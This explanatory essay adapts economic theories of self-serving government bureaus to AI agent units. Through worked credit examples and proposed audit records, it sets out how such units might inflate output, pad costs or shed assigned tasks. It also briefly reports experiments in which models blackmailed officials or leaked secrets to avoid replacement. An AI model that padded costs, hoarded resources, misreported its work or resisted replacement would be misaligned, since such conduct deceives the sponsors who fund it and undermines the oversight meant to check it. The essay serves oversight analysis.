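# How to tell whether an AI-run unit is inflating its output, padding its costs or reshaping its remit

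## The three behaviours and where the idea comes from

An AI-run unit is a group of AI agents that receives a budget and a set of tasks and decides for itself how to do them. AI agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that plan, use tools and act over many steps. Whoever funds such a unit faces a problem that governments face with their own departments, because the office that asks for the money is also the one that knows what the work costs. Between 1968 and 1991, economists and political scientists who studied government described three ways a publicly funded office may serve itself. It may produce more than its funder would choose to pay for, charge more than its output needs, or change what work it does. They had human officials in mind. Applying their ideas to AI agents is a proposal, and most of what anyone can say about these behaviours in AI-run units is still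 prediction.

Suppose a software company assigns a group of agents to maintain an ageing product. The agents sort bug reports, write fixes, update third-party libraries and answer engineers' questions. Every month the company gives them a computing budget, and they report what they did with it. The company is the *sponsor*, which funds the unit and receives its output. *Output* means completed tasks that the sponsor can use, such as a fix that passes review and ships. Messages between agents, drafts and abandoned code changes are only activity, and a unit can generate any amount of activity without benefiting the company. The *remit* is the set of tasks, permissions and responsibilities that the company has assigned to the unit. *Minimum cost* is the least the unit could spend to produce a given output at a given quality. *Slack* is the part of the budget above minimum cost, whether the unit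 leaves it unused, wastes it or spends it on its own aims.

A *budget-maximizing* unit seeks the largest total budget the company will grant, usually by producing more. Its agents would propose rewriting modules that nobody has complained about, add tests to code that the company is about to retire, and ask for more money to cover it all. Each job might be real and cheaply done, but the company would have stopped the work much earlier if it could have seen the value and cost of each job separately.

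A *slack-seeking* unit tries to get the widest possible gap between its budget and the minimum cost of its work. It would do roughly the work the company wanted but ask too much for it. If a library update needs one agent and one pass through the tests, the unit might quote for five agents and a dozen passes. It might then leave the difference as unused credit, spend it on pointless reruns, or use it to fund something the agents are pursuing for their own purposes.

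*Reshaping* could leave both the budget and the price of a fix where they were. Here the unit changes which tasks it does itself. It might keep the design of new features and send the dull tickets back to human staff, or on to some other group of agents, or leave them in the queue marked "needs clarification". After a year the company would own a design team that it never asked for. (Nothing stops a unit from doing two of these things at once, which is part of why telling them apart takes work.)

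### Three models of a self-serving office

The idea of the budget-maximizing office comes from William Niskanen, an economist who had spent years as a defence analyst. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) proposed that a bureaucrat maximizes the bureau's total budget, much as economists assume a firm maximizes profit. He argued that salary, perks, public reputation, power, patronage, ease of running the bureau and ease of changing it all rise with the budget, so even an official who cares little for money and sincerely wants to do good will want a bigger one. In his model, a bureau doesn't sell its output by the piece but offers its sponsor a whole programme for a whole budget, take it or leave it. It can therefore add extra output until the sponsor is barely better off than with nothing. The resulting bureau may produce up to twice as much as a competitive industry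 would under the same conditions. Yet over a wide range of cases its budget just covers the minimum cost of that output, so an audit for waste would find none.

Niskanen's 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, made the model famous. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), the model first assumed that sponsors passively accept or reject what the bureau proposes. It later allowed for the sponsor's members pursuing their self-interest too.

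In 1974 two Quebec academics, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, objected that officials care less about the size of the total budget than about the part they can use freely. This discretionary budget is the total minus the least it would cost to produce what the sponsor expects. Friedman illustrates the difference in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. Abe has a budget of ten million dollars but must spend $9,900,000 of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office rent. Bernie has one million dollars and no duties, and almost anyone would prefer his position to Abe's. Economists have used several names for the surplus. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, calls it "organizational slack", a term from the study of firms, and shows that an office seeking slack behaves very differently from one seeking size.

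In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) himself called his original theory incomplete and, in an important sense, wrong. Budget-maximizing had never fit well with his own experience, because wasteful production was common and the model treated it as a special case. Later evidence also showed that officials' salaries depend only weakly on the size of their bureau's budget. If bureaus instead maximize their discretionary budget, the theory predicts that the total budget is still too large, but output may be too small and inefficiency is normal. Officials can't take the surplus as income, so the bureau spends part of it on extra staff, equipment and office comforts, and part on things its political overseers want. Niskanen interprets the spending on overseers as a payment for being free to spend the rest.

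According to Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy set out to demolish the economists' arguments and ended up with an economic model of his own. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, Dunleavy (1985) complained that earlier writers were vague about what officials want and treated every bureau as a hierarchical line agency. He replaced Niskanen's single senior official in charge of each bureau with many officials whose influence rises with rank, which makes a bigger budget a good that all of them share. Junior staff get most of the benefit, while senior staff bear most of the burden of fighting for it. Senior staff would rather pursue work close to policy and power, wide discretion, a small team and freedom from routine management, so they will tend to hive off service delivery and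 keep a compact policy office. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping and set it out at length in a 1991 book, *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*. He still thought budget-maximizing likely where an office spends most of its money on its own operations.

### What the sponsor does not know

These authors disagree about what officials want, but they agree that officials can get it because the unit knows its minimum cost, or could find out, and the sponsor does not. A company that knew the library update needed one agent and one pass would refuse to pay for five agents and a dozen passes. If it knew the cost of every proposed rewrite, it could buy the worthwhile ones and decline the rest. If it could see that the unit would handle dull tickets cheaply, it would not accept that they were "unsuited to the unit". Dunleavy rejected other assumptions but kept the one that governments depend largely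 on bureaus for information about what output costs and what it is worth. Dollery and Hamburger list it among the assumptions he shares with Niskanen.

Wyckoff splits the bureau's advantage into knowledge of what inputs cost and knowledge of how much input the output requires, a distinction that is useful for AI. The sponsor of an AI-run unit is much better placed than a legislature to know the first, since computing has a known price and a billing system can count every token (the fragment of text, often part of a word, that language models read and write and in which their use is billed). This doesn't tell the sponsor how many tokens a task needs, because a meter shows only how many the unit used, which is an upper limit on how many it had to use.

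It isn't clear that the agents can predict their own costs either. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five leading models at work on four kinds of task, with no limit on spending. It then played each record back to the same model, one step at a time, and asked it either to give a range for its remaining cost or to declare the task impossible. In all twenty pairings of model and task type, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In successful runs on repairs to real software projects, which are close to the maintenance unit's work, the true figure fell inside the model's range in 44.3% of cases for the best estimator and 6.5% for the worst. On runs that were going to fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. Even a perfect estimator would struggle with how much costs vary. *Does Your Agent Need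 to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the same coding task took up to thirty times as many tokens in one run as in another.

So with present agents the gap may be partly ignorance on both sides. That does less damage to the models than one might think. Niskanen had already written that a bureau with money to spare "has no incentive to either know or reveal its minimum cost function". Slack can build up without anyone having calculated it. It does matter for deliberate padding, because an agent can't knowingly quote above a cost that it doesn't know, although it could still learn to ask for a comfortable margin. And the errors that Lin and colleagues measured run the other way, towards quotes that are too low. (Their models had nothing to gain from a high answer, so this says little about a unit whose next budget depends on its estimate.)

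Sponsors can fight back. Wyckoff lists close scrutiny of proposed budgets, strict reporting rules, comparison with other bureaus, watchdog agencies, and giving two bureaus the same job. All of these take time and money, so a sensible sponsor uses each only until a further dollar of checking saves less than a dollar. The political scientists Miller and Moe modelled the bargaining between bureau and legislature and found that a budget-maximizing bureau need not end up producing too much; much depends on how the legislature chooses to oversee it. In Niskanen's reassessment, legislators monitor too little because each of them gets only a small share of any saving. A private company keeps what it saves, so it seems to have a stronger incentive to monitor. But the manager who looks after the agents may not keep any of the saving, and would then have as little reason to monitor as the legislators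 do.

### Whether the models carry over to AI agents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make the fullest argument for applying this kind of theory to AI in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows things the principal doesn't and who may want something else. Agency loss is the shortfall between what the principal intended and what happens. Rauba and colleagues write mainly about systems in which a supervising model splits up a job, hands the pieces to other models and combines their answers, but they also mean the argument to cover humans who delegate to AI. They say the framework applies whenever the parties have unequal information and conflicting goals.

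They argue that information is unequal because each agent gets its own instructions, tools and intermediate results, which nobody else sees automatically. To be fully informed, the principal would have to take in every agent's tool calls, documents and reasoning. A human principal can't do this, because the checking may take longer than the task and because the reasoning a model writes down may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. A supervising model can keep checking for longer, but it has a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and tends to lose information in long inputs. Some relevant information therefore stays hidden. Economists distinguish two forms of this problem. In the maintenance unit, overstating the difficulty of an update before the company sets the budget would be a case of hidden information, or adverse selection. Running needless test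 passes afterwards would be hidden action, or moral hazard.

This part of the argument is persuasive within its limits, but the evidence for conflicting goals is weaker here. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments such as those Anthropic reported in 2025, which deliberately left models in simulated workplaces with no harmless way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The models sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. Rauba and colleagues themselves say the misbehaviour is avoidable when the model faces neither a goal conflict nor a threat, which is presumably the case in most software maintenance on most days. The experiments show that an AI agent can act against its principal, but not that it would seek a bigger budget.

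Rauba and colleagues answer three objections. One is that real people don't maximize utility consistently, so there is little reason to expect language models to do so. They reply that rationality is a deliberate simplification, useful even for humans, and that it suits AI agents better because developers explicitly train them to optimize an objective. But training on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it in use, and the objective is rarely the size of a budget. The reply therefore supports looking for patterns that reward could have produced, but not assuming that AI agents have the particular goals Niskanen or Dunleavy wrote into their models.

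Rauba and colleagues doubt another objection, that hidden information is a technical problem that will disappear once AI systems can observe each other completely. They say that models store and process information internally in forms nobody can yet reliably read, and that monitoring will stay costly in any case, since there would be little point in delegating if it were free. The objection is stronger for budgets than they allow, because a sponsor can count an agent's tokens or give the same ticket to a second unit without reading the agent's internal states. Such checks cost something and don't close the information gap about minimum cost, but they narrow it a good deal.

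The last objection is that the economists' remedies won't work on machines. In reply, the paper names two remedies, limiting what the agent can do and designing incentives that make it want to do the right thing. Limits plainly work on software, but incentives are harder. To explain incentives, the paper uses the example of a mine owner who can't see whether a worker is trying. On a flat wage, the worker shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find, the worker tries and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus works because the worker wants the money. The equivalent for a group of coding agents is an open question, and Rauba and colleagues concede that even the idea of a contract with a language model is ill-defined.

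The most awkward remaining difference between an agency and an AI-run unit is motive. Agents draw no salary, and most of the other items on Niskanen's list have no clear counterpart either. For the models to apply, something else must drive agents' behaviour as those motives drive people's. Rauba and colleagues mention candidates in passing: preferences left over from training, goals that arise from the situation or the instructions, and the long-standing argument that some intermediate goals are useful whatever the final goal is. We can roughly predict how each would affect the maintenance unit.

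If the developers trained the agents by rewarding fixes that pass a set of tests, without penalising token use, another attempt or check could only help, and the agents would learn to keep going. The accounts would show slack even though nobody had sought it. If the rewards also came more reliably from well-specified coding jobs than from vague customer complaints, the same training might lead the unit to favour the coding jobs, which would look like reshaping its remit.

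Instructions can produce this behaviour faster. A company that tells the unit to close as many tickets as possible, and never mentions cost, has more or less ordered it to act as a budget-maximizer.

The argument from generally useful resources is the most worrying but has the least support. Spare computing and wider permissions help with almost any aim, so an agent with a lasting aim of its own would have a particular reason to build up slack, the part of the budget that the sponsor hasn't tied to a task. But the agent would have to keep that aim from one budget round to the next and plan around it. Habits left by training and badly chosen targets don't require this, so they seem the more likely causes in an ordinary deployment.

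An agent trained hard to finish tasks resembles what the economist Anthony Downs called "zealots", officials devoted to what their bureau produces. Niskanen later treated zealots as the special case in which something like his first model still holds, because they cut waste to raise output further. He thought that zealots usually lose, because colleagues and politicians have other uses for the money. A unit of agents that all had the same training might contain no such colleagues. If so, over-production could be a more serious risk in AI-run units than it proved to be in government.

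Dunleavy's model probably transfers least well to AI-run units. It depends on a conflict of interest between ranks, and a unit whose agents are all copies of one model may not have ranks in any sense that matters. The agent that divides up the work is the closest equivalent to a senior official, and it can choose which tasks to keep and which to pass on. But it has no obvious reason to prefer policy work to bug reports, unless it acquired one in training.

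### What has been tried so far

Limited searches, the most recent covering only preprints, have found no published study that tests an AI-run unit for any of the three behaviours, though one may exist. Some work addresses related questions. The survey *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024) describes an early experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents built on language models overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This is a conflict between principal and agent, but the agents had no budget to enlarge or remit to alter.

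*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of economic choices under a budget, comes closer. On 72 questions answerable from cheap evidence, the experimenters raised the budget from 90 units to 240 and then 480, and all three models spent more at each step. The Gemini model's average spending rose from 116 units to 191 and then 248, and its use of an expensive "deep research" option, which these questions didn't need, rose from 1.4% of cases to 19.4%. This looks a lot like slack, but the experimenters set the budgets and the models couldn't influence the next one, so the result doesn't show whether the models were seeking resources or reasonably guessing that a large budget meant a hard question. GPT-5.4 also made the opposite mistake. On a different set of questions, where the expensive option was needed and the loosest budget covered it, the model bought it in 3 of 115 cases.

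Nabi and colleagues gave an open coding model 136 small programs to repair, four times each. In one version of the experiment, they told the model it had a total budget of 1,532 tokens but did not enforce it. The runs averaged 9,281 tokens, about six times the stated budget, compared with 10,088 when they mentioned no budget. A human office that exceeded its budget by that much would be expected to explain why. The model, though, had nothing to gain from the extra tokens. Most of the tokens used came from 121 of the 544 runs, in which the model kept working until it hit a 40,000-token ceiling that nobody had told it about.

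## What each behaviour predicts, in one set of numbers

Suppose the software company pays its maintenance unit in credits. The most useful task waiting for the unit is worth 99 credits to the company, the next 98, and so on, so that the nth task is worth 100 − n. Each task costs 60 credits of computing, which is the least it could cost. The company does not know this figure, but the agents do (a generous assumption, given how badly present models estimate their own costs). Every month the unit offers to do a number of tasks for a total charge, and the company must take the whole offer or refuse it and get nothing.

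To see what a batch is worth, multiply the number of tasks by their average value. Values start near 100 and fall by one with each task, so the average over Q tasks is about 100 − Q/2:

Value of Q tasks = Q × (100 − Q/2) = 100Q − Q²/2

True cost of Q tasks = 60Q

(Adding up 99, 98, 97 and so on gives slightly less, 3,180 credits instead of 3,200 for forty tasks. The smooth formula keeps the numbers round.)

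An honest unit keeps taking on tasks as long as the next one is worth at least what it costs. The 40th task is worth 60 and costs 60, so the unit stops there and charges 40 × 60 = 2,400. The tasks are worth 80 each on average, or 40 × 80 = 3,200 in total, which leaves the company 800 credits better off.

A budget-maximizing unit does not stop at 40. The 41st task is worth 59 and costs 60, so doing it wastes one credit, but the company still has nearly all of its 800-credit gain and will accept the larger offer. The unit can go on adding loss-making tasks until the gain is gone. That happens when the value of the batch equals its cost:

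100Q − Q²/2 = 60Q, so 100 − Q/2 = 60, so Q = 80

The unit does 80 tasks and charges 4,800 credits. Each task actually cost 60, so there is no slack, but the 80th was worth only 20 to the company.

The company will pay a slack-seeking unit up to the full value of a batch, so the gap between charge and cost can be as large as 100Q − Q²/2 − 60Q. The nth task adds 100 − n to what the unit can charge and 60 to what it must spend, so the gap grows up to the 40th task and shrinks after it. The unit therefore does the same 40 tasks as the honest one and charges 3,200 for them, of which 800 is slack. Migué and Bélanger (1974) brought this result to the study of government in *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion*. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, describes it as production up to the point where one more unit of output adds as much to cost as to the budget.

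Conybeare also explains why the 800 credits would be hard to see. The sponsor would probably take back any surplus that appeared in the accounts, so the office has to turn it into higher costs. If the maintenance unit spent the credits on needless test passes, the company's own billing system would show 3,200 credits of computing, not the 2,400 the work needed.

A unit that wants some extra output and some slack might do 60 tasks. Their average value is 70 credits, so it can charge 60 × 70 = 4,200. The work costs 3,600, which leaves 600 credits of slack.

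The agents in a reshaping unit do only the 10 tasks they prefer, at a cost of 600 credits, and pass the other 30 to human staff or another group of agents. If those others also need 60 credits a task, the 30 tasks cost 1,800 credits, and the company gets all 40 tasks for 2,400, as it would from the honest unit.

| Unit | Tasks completed | Charge | True cost | Slack | Task mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
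| Honest | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | Unit does all 40 |
| Budget-maximizing | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 | Unit does all 80 |
| Slack-seeking | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 | Unit does all 40 |
| Seeking both | 60 | 4,200 | 3,600 | 600 | Unit does all 60 |
| Reshaping | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | Unit does 10, others do 30 |

Checking whether the company got its money's worth does little to help a manager tell these behaviours apart, because the budget-maximizer, the slack-seeker and the unit that wants both all charge exactly what their work is worth, leaving the company with no gain. The price per task isn't enough either. The budget-maximizer charges 60 credits a task, the same as the honest unit, but does too much work, while the slack-seeker does the right amount at 80 credits a task. The reshaper matches the honest unit in both price per task and amount of work, so a manager would need a record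 of who did which task to tell them apart.

### Niskanen's equations and his two cases

The 60-credit example is a simple version of the model that Niskanen published in 1968. He wrote the value of one more unit of output to the sponsor, V, and the least that one more unit could cost the bureau, C, as straight lines:

V = a − bQ

C = c + 2dQ

Here a is the value of the very first unit and b is how fast value falls as output grows. The first unit costs c, and d governs how fast costs rise. Adding up over all the units gives the largest budget the sponsor would accept, B, and the minimum total cost, TC:

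B = aQ − (b/2)Q²

TC = cQ + dQ²

For the maintenance unit, a = 100, b = 1, c = 60 and d = 0, since every task costs the same.

Two things can stop a budget-maximizer from growing. One is demand. The budget stops rising when another unit of output is worth nothing to the sponsor, which happens at Q = a/b, or 100 tasks for the maintenance unit. The other is cost, because the bureau has to be able to deliver what it promised. Setting B equal to TC and solving for Q gives

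Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d)

which is 80 tasks for the maintenance unit. The bureau stops at whichever limit it reaches first. The two coincide when a = 2bc/(b − 2d), and demand becomes the limit when a is higher than that. For the maintenance unit the switch comes at a = 120, or, if a stays at 100, at a true cost of 50 credits per task. (If costs rise so steeply that 2d is at least as large as b, cost is always the limit.)

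When cost limits the bureau's output, the budget just covers the minimum cost, and in Niskanen's words there is no "fat" in the bureau. He gave a numerical example with a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, while the bureau produces about 167 on a budget of 19,444. The last unit costs about 158 to make and is worth about 33.

When demand is the limit, there is waste. Take a second maintenance unit with the same list of jobs but a true cost of 40 credits per task. It could cover the cost of 120 tasks, but any task after the 100th has negative value to the company and would lower the unit's budget. So the unit does 100 tasks and charges 5,000 credits for work that costs 4,000, leaving 1,000 in slack. The unit wasn't trying to create slack. It couldn't find any more work that would raise its budget, and it had no reason to cut its budget by charging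 less.

Finding that a fifth of a unit's budget is waste doesn't show that the unit is slack-seeking, because a pure budget-maximizer would leave exactly the same waste. An overseer could tell them apart by how much work they do. With tasks at 40 credits, a slack-seeker would do 60 of them, as an honest unit would, and charge 4,200 credits, including 1,800 of slack. A budget-maximizer would do 100, and the last few would be worth almost nothing. In this model, finding no slack is strong evidence against slack-seeking, but an overseer who finds some can't rule out budget-maximizing without also checking the value of the unit's least useful work.

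Niskanen warned against working out a bureau's costs from its budgets. A demand-limited bureau charges what each amount of output is worth to the sponsor, so its budgets reflect the sponsor's valuation and contain no information about cost. If the company asked the second unit for quotes on 50, 60 and 70 tasks, the unit would ask for 3,750, 4,200 and 4,550 credits. The first step up adds 450 credits and the next adds 350, so the work seems to get cheaper with scale, but ten more tasks always cost 400. An analyst who fitted a cost curve to those quotes would be measuring the company's preferences. Niskanen thought such a bureau's minimum cost could be estimated only by studying in detail how it does the work and what its inputs cost.

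A bureau with several products can be in both conditions at once. Niskanen expected the US Department of Defense to try to cut costs on the outputs where cost was the limit, and to keep costs on the others high enough to use up the money available. The maintenance unit could likewise cut costs on bug fixes while padding them on library updates, and an average over all its work would hide this.

He also expected bureaus to work hard to persuade people that their output is needed. In the 60-credit example, if the agents convince the company that every task is worth 10 credits more than it thought, the budget-maximizer can do 100 tasks instead of 80, and its budget rises from 4,800 to 6,000. The slack-seeker gains too, as its slack rises from 800 to 1,250. A steady stream of messages about urgent technical debt would therefore fit either behaviour, as well as an honest unit that has found urgent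 technical debt.

### Slack plotted against budget

The unit that wants some of both suggests that slack-seeking and budget-maximizing are not really separate kinds of behaviour, and Wyckoff drew a curve that makes this precise. Put the total budget on the horizontal axis and slack on the vertical one. Wyckoff proves that a bureau seeking either thing will always push its sponsor to the point where the sponsor would be just as well off without it. So once the bureau has chosen its budget, it has no further choices to make. The budget determines how much output the sponsor must get in return, the output determines the cost, and whatever remains is slack. He writes this as

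S = E − c × q(y − tE, u₀)

S is slack, E is the budget and c is the cost per unit of output. The sponsor has income y and pays a share t of the budget, and u₀ is how well off it would be with no bureau at all. The function q gives the output needed to keep the sponsor at that level. For the maintenance unit, the same idea gives

Slack = Budget − 60 × (100 − √(10,000 − 2 × Budget))

where the part in brackets is the number of tasks that are together worth the budget.

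The curve starts at zero slack and rises with the budget. At a budget of 1,800, the unit does 20 tasks and has 600 credits of slack. Slack peaks at 800 when the budget is 3,200, then falls to 600 at 4,200 and zero at 4,800. No unit that wanted either slack or budget would stay on the rising part, because a unit at 1,800, for example, could have the same slack with a budget of 4,200. The pure slack-seeker is therefore at the peak, the pure budget-maximizer is at 4,800, and mixtures of the two are in between.

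The number of tasks a unit chooses depends on how it weighs slack against budget. One that valued a credit of slack twice as much as a credit of budget would choose 60 tasks, like the mixed unit in the table. The shape of the curve also means that even a mild liking for the other goal can move a unit away from a pure type. Going from 40 tasks to 41 adds about 60 credits to the budget and reduces slack by half a credit, so a slack-seeker that cared even a little about size would do some extra work. A unit that valued slack ten times as much as budget would still do about 45 tasks. For a unit doing 80 tasks, giving up the last one loses about 20 credits of budget and gains about 40 of slack. If AI-run units do behave in these ways, an overseer should expect far more mixtures than pure types.

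The curve also shows why the second maintenance unit, the one with 40-credit tasks, had slack without seeking it. Its slack peaks at 1,800 credits with a budget of 4,200, then falls, but is still 1,000 credits at a budget of 5,000. The curve stops there because the company would not pay more than that for any amount of work.

The honest unit has a budget of 2,400 and no slack, so it is off the curve. A unit that took everything it could from the company would have about 730 credits of slack at the same budget. The reshaping unit has the same budget and slack as the honest one, so plotting slack against budget can't distinguish the two.

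### If the company can refuse part of the offer

The prediction of 80 tasks depends on the company having to take all of them or none. If it could buy the first 40 at 60 credits each and decline the rest, the budget-maximizer could not pay for its loss-making work. According to Friedman, the bureau in Niskanen's theory prevents this by finding the largest output whose cost is just below its value, then exaggerating the cost of any smaller amount until that amount no longer seems worth buying. The maintenance unit would offer 80 tasks for 4,800 credits, or 60 each. Asked for only 40, it would have to quote more than 3,200, or over 80 each. An overseer could therefore look for a quote per task that jumps when the company asks for less, although real economies of scale would produce the same pattern.

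Whether an AI-run unit can make an all-or-nothing offer depends on how its sponsor pays. A fixed monthly budget for "maintenance" is close to such an offer, but a price per completed ticket is not, unless the agents decide what counts as a ticket. They could then propose rewriting an entire module as one ticket, combining twenty worthless changes with twenty good ones.

Conybeare argues that the whole overproduction result depends on this bargaining power. A take-it-or-leave-it offer lets the bureau collect the full value of every unit of output, high for the early ones and low for the late ones, which economists call perfect price discrimination. He thinks it implausible that a bureau would have this much power, and takes up a remedy from the economist Earl Thompson. The sponsor knows its own valuation, so it can answer any offer with a flat rate per unit, equal to what the last unit is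 worth to it. If the maintenance unit offers 80 tasks, and the 80th is worth 20 credits to the company, the company offers 80 × 20 = 1,600. The work costs 4,800, so the unit has to offer fewer tasks. It breaks even only at 40 tasks, where the company pays 60 each. The budget-maximizer ends up doing the same amount of work at the same price as an honest unit would, without the company learning what a task costs.

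Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) separates whether the sponsor pays a flat price per unit from whether the bureau knows how much the sponsor values its output. Niskanen's model combines the two.

Suppose the company pays the same price for every task and the agents know its valuation. At a price of p credits the company will buy 100 − p tasks, because it stops when the next one is worth less than the price. The budget-maximizer wants the largest value of p × (100 − p), which occurs at a price of 50. But each task costs 60 credits to do, so it quotes 60 and does 40 tasks. The slack-seeker wants the largest value of (p − 60) × (100 − p), so it quotes 80 and does 20 tasks, for 400 credits of slack. (This follows Miller and Moe's remark in a footnote that an official who seeks slack will behave like a profit-making firm.) The slack-seeker therefore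 does half as much work as it did under the all-or-nothing offer, when it did the right amount.

Now suppose the company hides its valuation and makes the unit first state how much work it would do at each possible price. A budget-maximizer that takes the price as given wants to do as much work as that price can pay for. Its best answer is therefore its true average cost, which here means offering any number of tasks at 60 credits each and none for less. The slack-seeker's best answer is the true cost of each additional task, which is also 60 credits. The company then buys 40 tasks from either unit.

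The table compares the three ways of buying. The last column shows the second maintenance unit, which would do 60 tasks if it were honest.

| How the company buys | Budget-maximizer, tasks cost 60 | Slack-seeker, tasks cost 60 | Budget-maximizer, tasks cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing offer | 80 tasks for 4,800, no slack | 40 tasks for 3,200, slack 800 | 100 tasks for 5,000, slack 1,000 |
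| One price per task, valuation known | 40 tasks for 2,400, no slack | 20 tasks for 1,600, slack 400 | 50 tasks for 2,500, slack 500 |
| One price per task, valuation hidden | 40 tasks for 2,400, no slack | 40 tasks for 2,400, no slack | 60 tasks for 2,400, no slack |

The middle entry in the last column is the strangest. A unit that wants the biggest possible budget does too little work and wastes a fifth of its money, because at a flat price, doing more would mean accepting a lower rate on every task. Miller and Moe, and separately Conybeare, find that a budget-maximizing bureau can underproduce in this way. So a company that pays by the ticket can't use a unit's low output to rule out budget-maximizing.

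These results are simpler than they would be if the cost per task rose with output. Miller and Moe write the sponsor's total value as aQ − bQ², which makes their b half of Niskanen's, or 0.5 for the maintenance unit. When cost limits output, the price is flat and the bureau knows the valuation, they find that the bureau produces (a − c)/(2b + d), while the best output for society is (a − c)/(2(b + d)). Both equal 40 tasks when d is zero, which means the cost per task is flat. When d is positive, the bureau produces too much, though still less than Niskanen predicted. Conybeare thinks they picked the wrong benchmark for a competitive industry with rising costs, but that disagreement also disappears when costs are flat.

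The company loses this protection if it drops the flat price and will consider any schedule of charges, because a unit that knows the valuation can then match its quotes to it exactly. According to Miller and Moe, output then returns to the level Niskanen predicted, as long as the overseers value the work as the sponsor as a whole does. For the maintenance unit, that means 80 tasks for 4,800. They conclude that a crude rule such as "we pay one price per unit" protects a sponsor even if the sponsor adopted it out of habit and doesn't know what the work costs. Hiding the valuation also works without a flat price, but it is harder to keep up because every decision about what to buy reveals something about the valuation. Miller and Moe warn that budgeting systems that make a legislature spell out its goals give the bureau the information it needs to extract more.

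Secrecy would be harder still for a company with an AI-run unit. The agents read the tickets, the priority labels and perhaps the estimates of revenue at risk, and they need much of this information to choose sensible work, so withholding it would make maintenance worse. A fixed price per task seems a more practical defence, provided that somebody outside the unit decides what counts as a task.

Output also depends on who oversees the bureau. Miller and Moe consider a legislature of three equal groups that split the cost equally. In their extreme case, the group in charge of the bureau values the first unit of output at twice the average, another group values it at nothing, and the middle group values it at the average. The group in charge puts a single proposal to the vote, and the middle group accepts anything that leaves it no worse off. Output then returns to Niskanen's level even with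 a flat price, and hiding the valuation doesn't reduce it. In the software company, the equivalent would be a product team that gets most of the benefit from the maintenance unit, pays a third of its costs and negotiates its budget. That team would willingly approve 80 tasks, and replacing the agents wouldn't solve the overproduction.

Competition between suppliers can partly replace keeping the valuation secret. Miller and Moe argue that when bureaus compete, their bids reveal what the work costs, which moves the result towards the one for a hidden valuation. Conybeare agrees that a bureau with competitors is unlikely to keep its power to price-discriminate, but he warns that suppliers may collude. Two units that run the same model might both pad their costs without colluding, since they could have learned the same habits in training.

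Evidence from real governments gives little support to the strong version of the theory. A budget-maximizer should never produce so much that additional output shrinks its budget. Conybeare cites a 1981 survey by Thomas McGuire that covered three studies of public spending and 19 estimates of how output and budget per unit move together. In only six of the estimates did more output bring in more money. In the other 13, the agencies seemed to be producing more than would maximize their budgets, which contradicts the 1968 theory of an all-powerful bureau. McGuire pointed out that most such studies looked at local governments, where sponsors know more and get more involved.

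Conybeare explains these as weaker bureaus, paid at something like a flat rate, whose sponsors were pushing them to do more. The second maintenance unit shows how this could happen. Left alone under a flat price, it does 50 tasks for 2,500 credits. The company would prefer 60. If the company pushes it up to 55, where the last task is worth 45, the budget falls to 55 × 45 = 2,475. The unit is now producing more than it would if left alone, but less than the company wants, and someone who looked only at the link between output and budget could easily mistake it for an overproducer.

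## Which records to keep before judging a unit

A company that saw only the maintenance unit's own totals could misread it badly. The reshaping unit does only 10 of the month's 40 tasks itself. If it reports 40 closed tickets and only its own 600 credits of computing, each task appears to cost 15 credits, a quarter of the true cost. The company would probably reward it with more work.

To avoid this mistake, the company needs a record of who did each task, and it needs separate records to check for the other behaviours. It has to start keeping them before it suspects anything, because old quotes and the tickets the unit turned away are hard to recover later. The list below is a proposal based on the predictions in the numerical example, and nobody appears to have tried it on a working AI-run unit.

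| Record | What it measures | Who should hold it | What goes unseen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered compute | Tokens, accelerator hours (time on the chips that run the models), tool calls and agents started, for each task | The team that runs the company's computing accounts | Slack-seeking: the unit could report any cost it liked |
| The unit's estimates and cost reports | What the unit said a task would cost, and later said it had cost | The company, in dated copies that the unit can't edit | Slack-seeking through high quotes, and quotes that jump when the company asks for less |
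| Task register | Every task proposed, done, declined or waiting, and who asked for it | The company's ticket system | Budget-maximizing: work the unit invented looks like demand |
| Acceptance | Whether the company took the finished work and used it | The engineers who receive the work | Budget-maximizing: activity passes for output |
| Handoff log | Work sent to other agents, contractors or human staff, and what it cost them | The company, with confirmation from whoever received the work | Reshaping |

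The top two rows differ in who produces the figure. *Metered cost* is resource use recorded by a system outside the unit's control. *Reported cost* is what the unit says its work cost or will cost.

A meter is only useful if the agents can't go around it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe such a meter in *Bounded Autonomy*, although they designed it to stop outsiders from tricking agents into wasting tokens. Every call to a model or a tool passes through a gateway, and the operator keeps the access credentials, so an agent has no other route. The gateway charges each call to an item on a fixed list of subtasks. An agent can't get a fresh budget by retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask.

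Token totals are more useful with a breakdown by origin. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens into user input, the model's reasoning, messages between agents, material from tools and searches, and the final output. A total can jump for reasons unrelated to the unit's aims. When Chen and colleagues inserted 512 kilobytes of repetitive text into a tool's reply once per task, an agent without their controls went from using about 179,000 tokens to 913,000. In a log with only totals, that increase would look like heavy padding.

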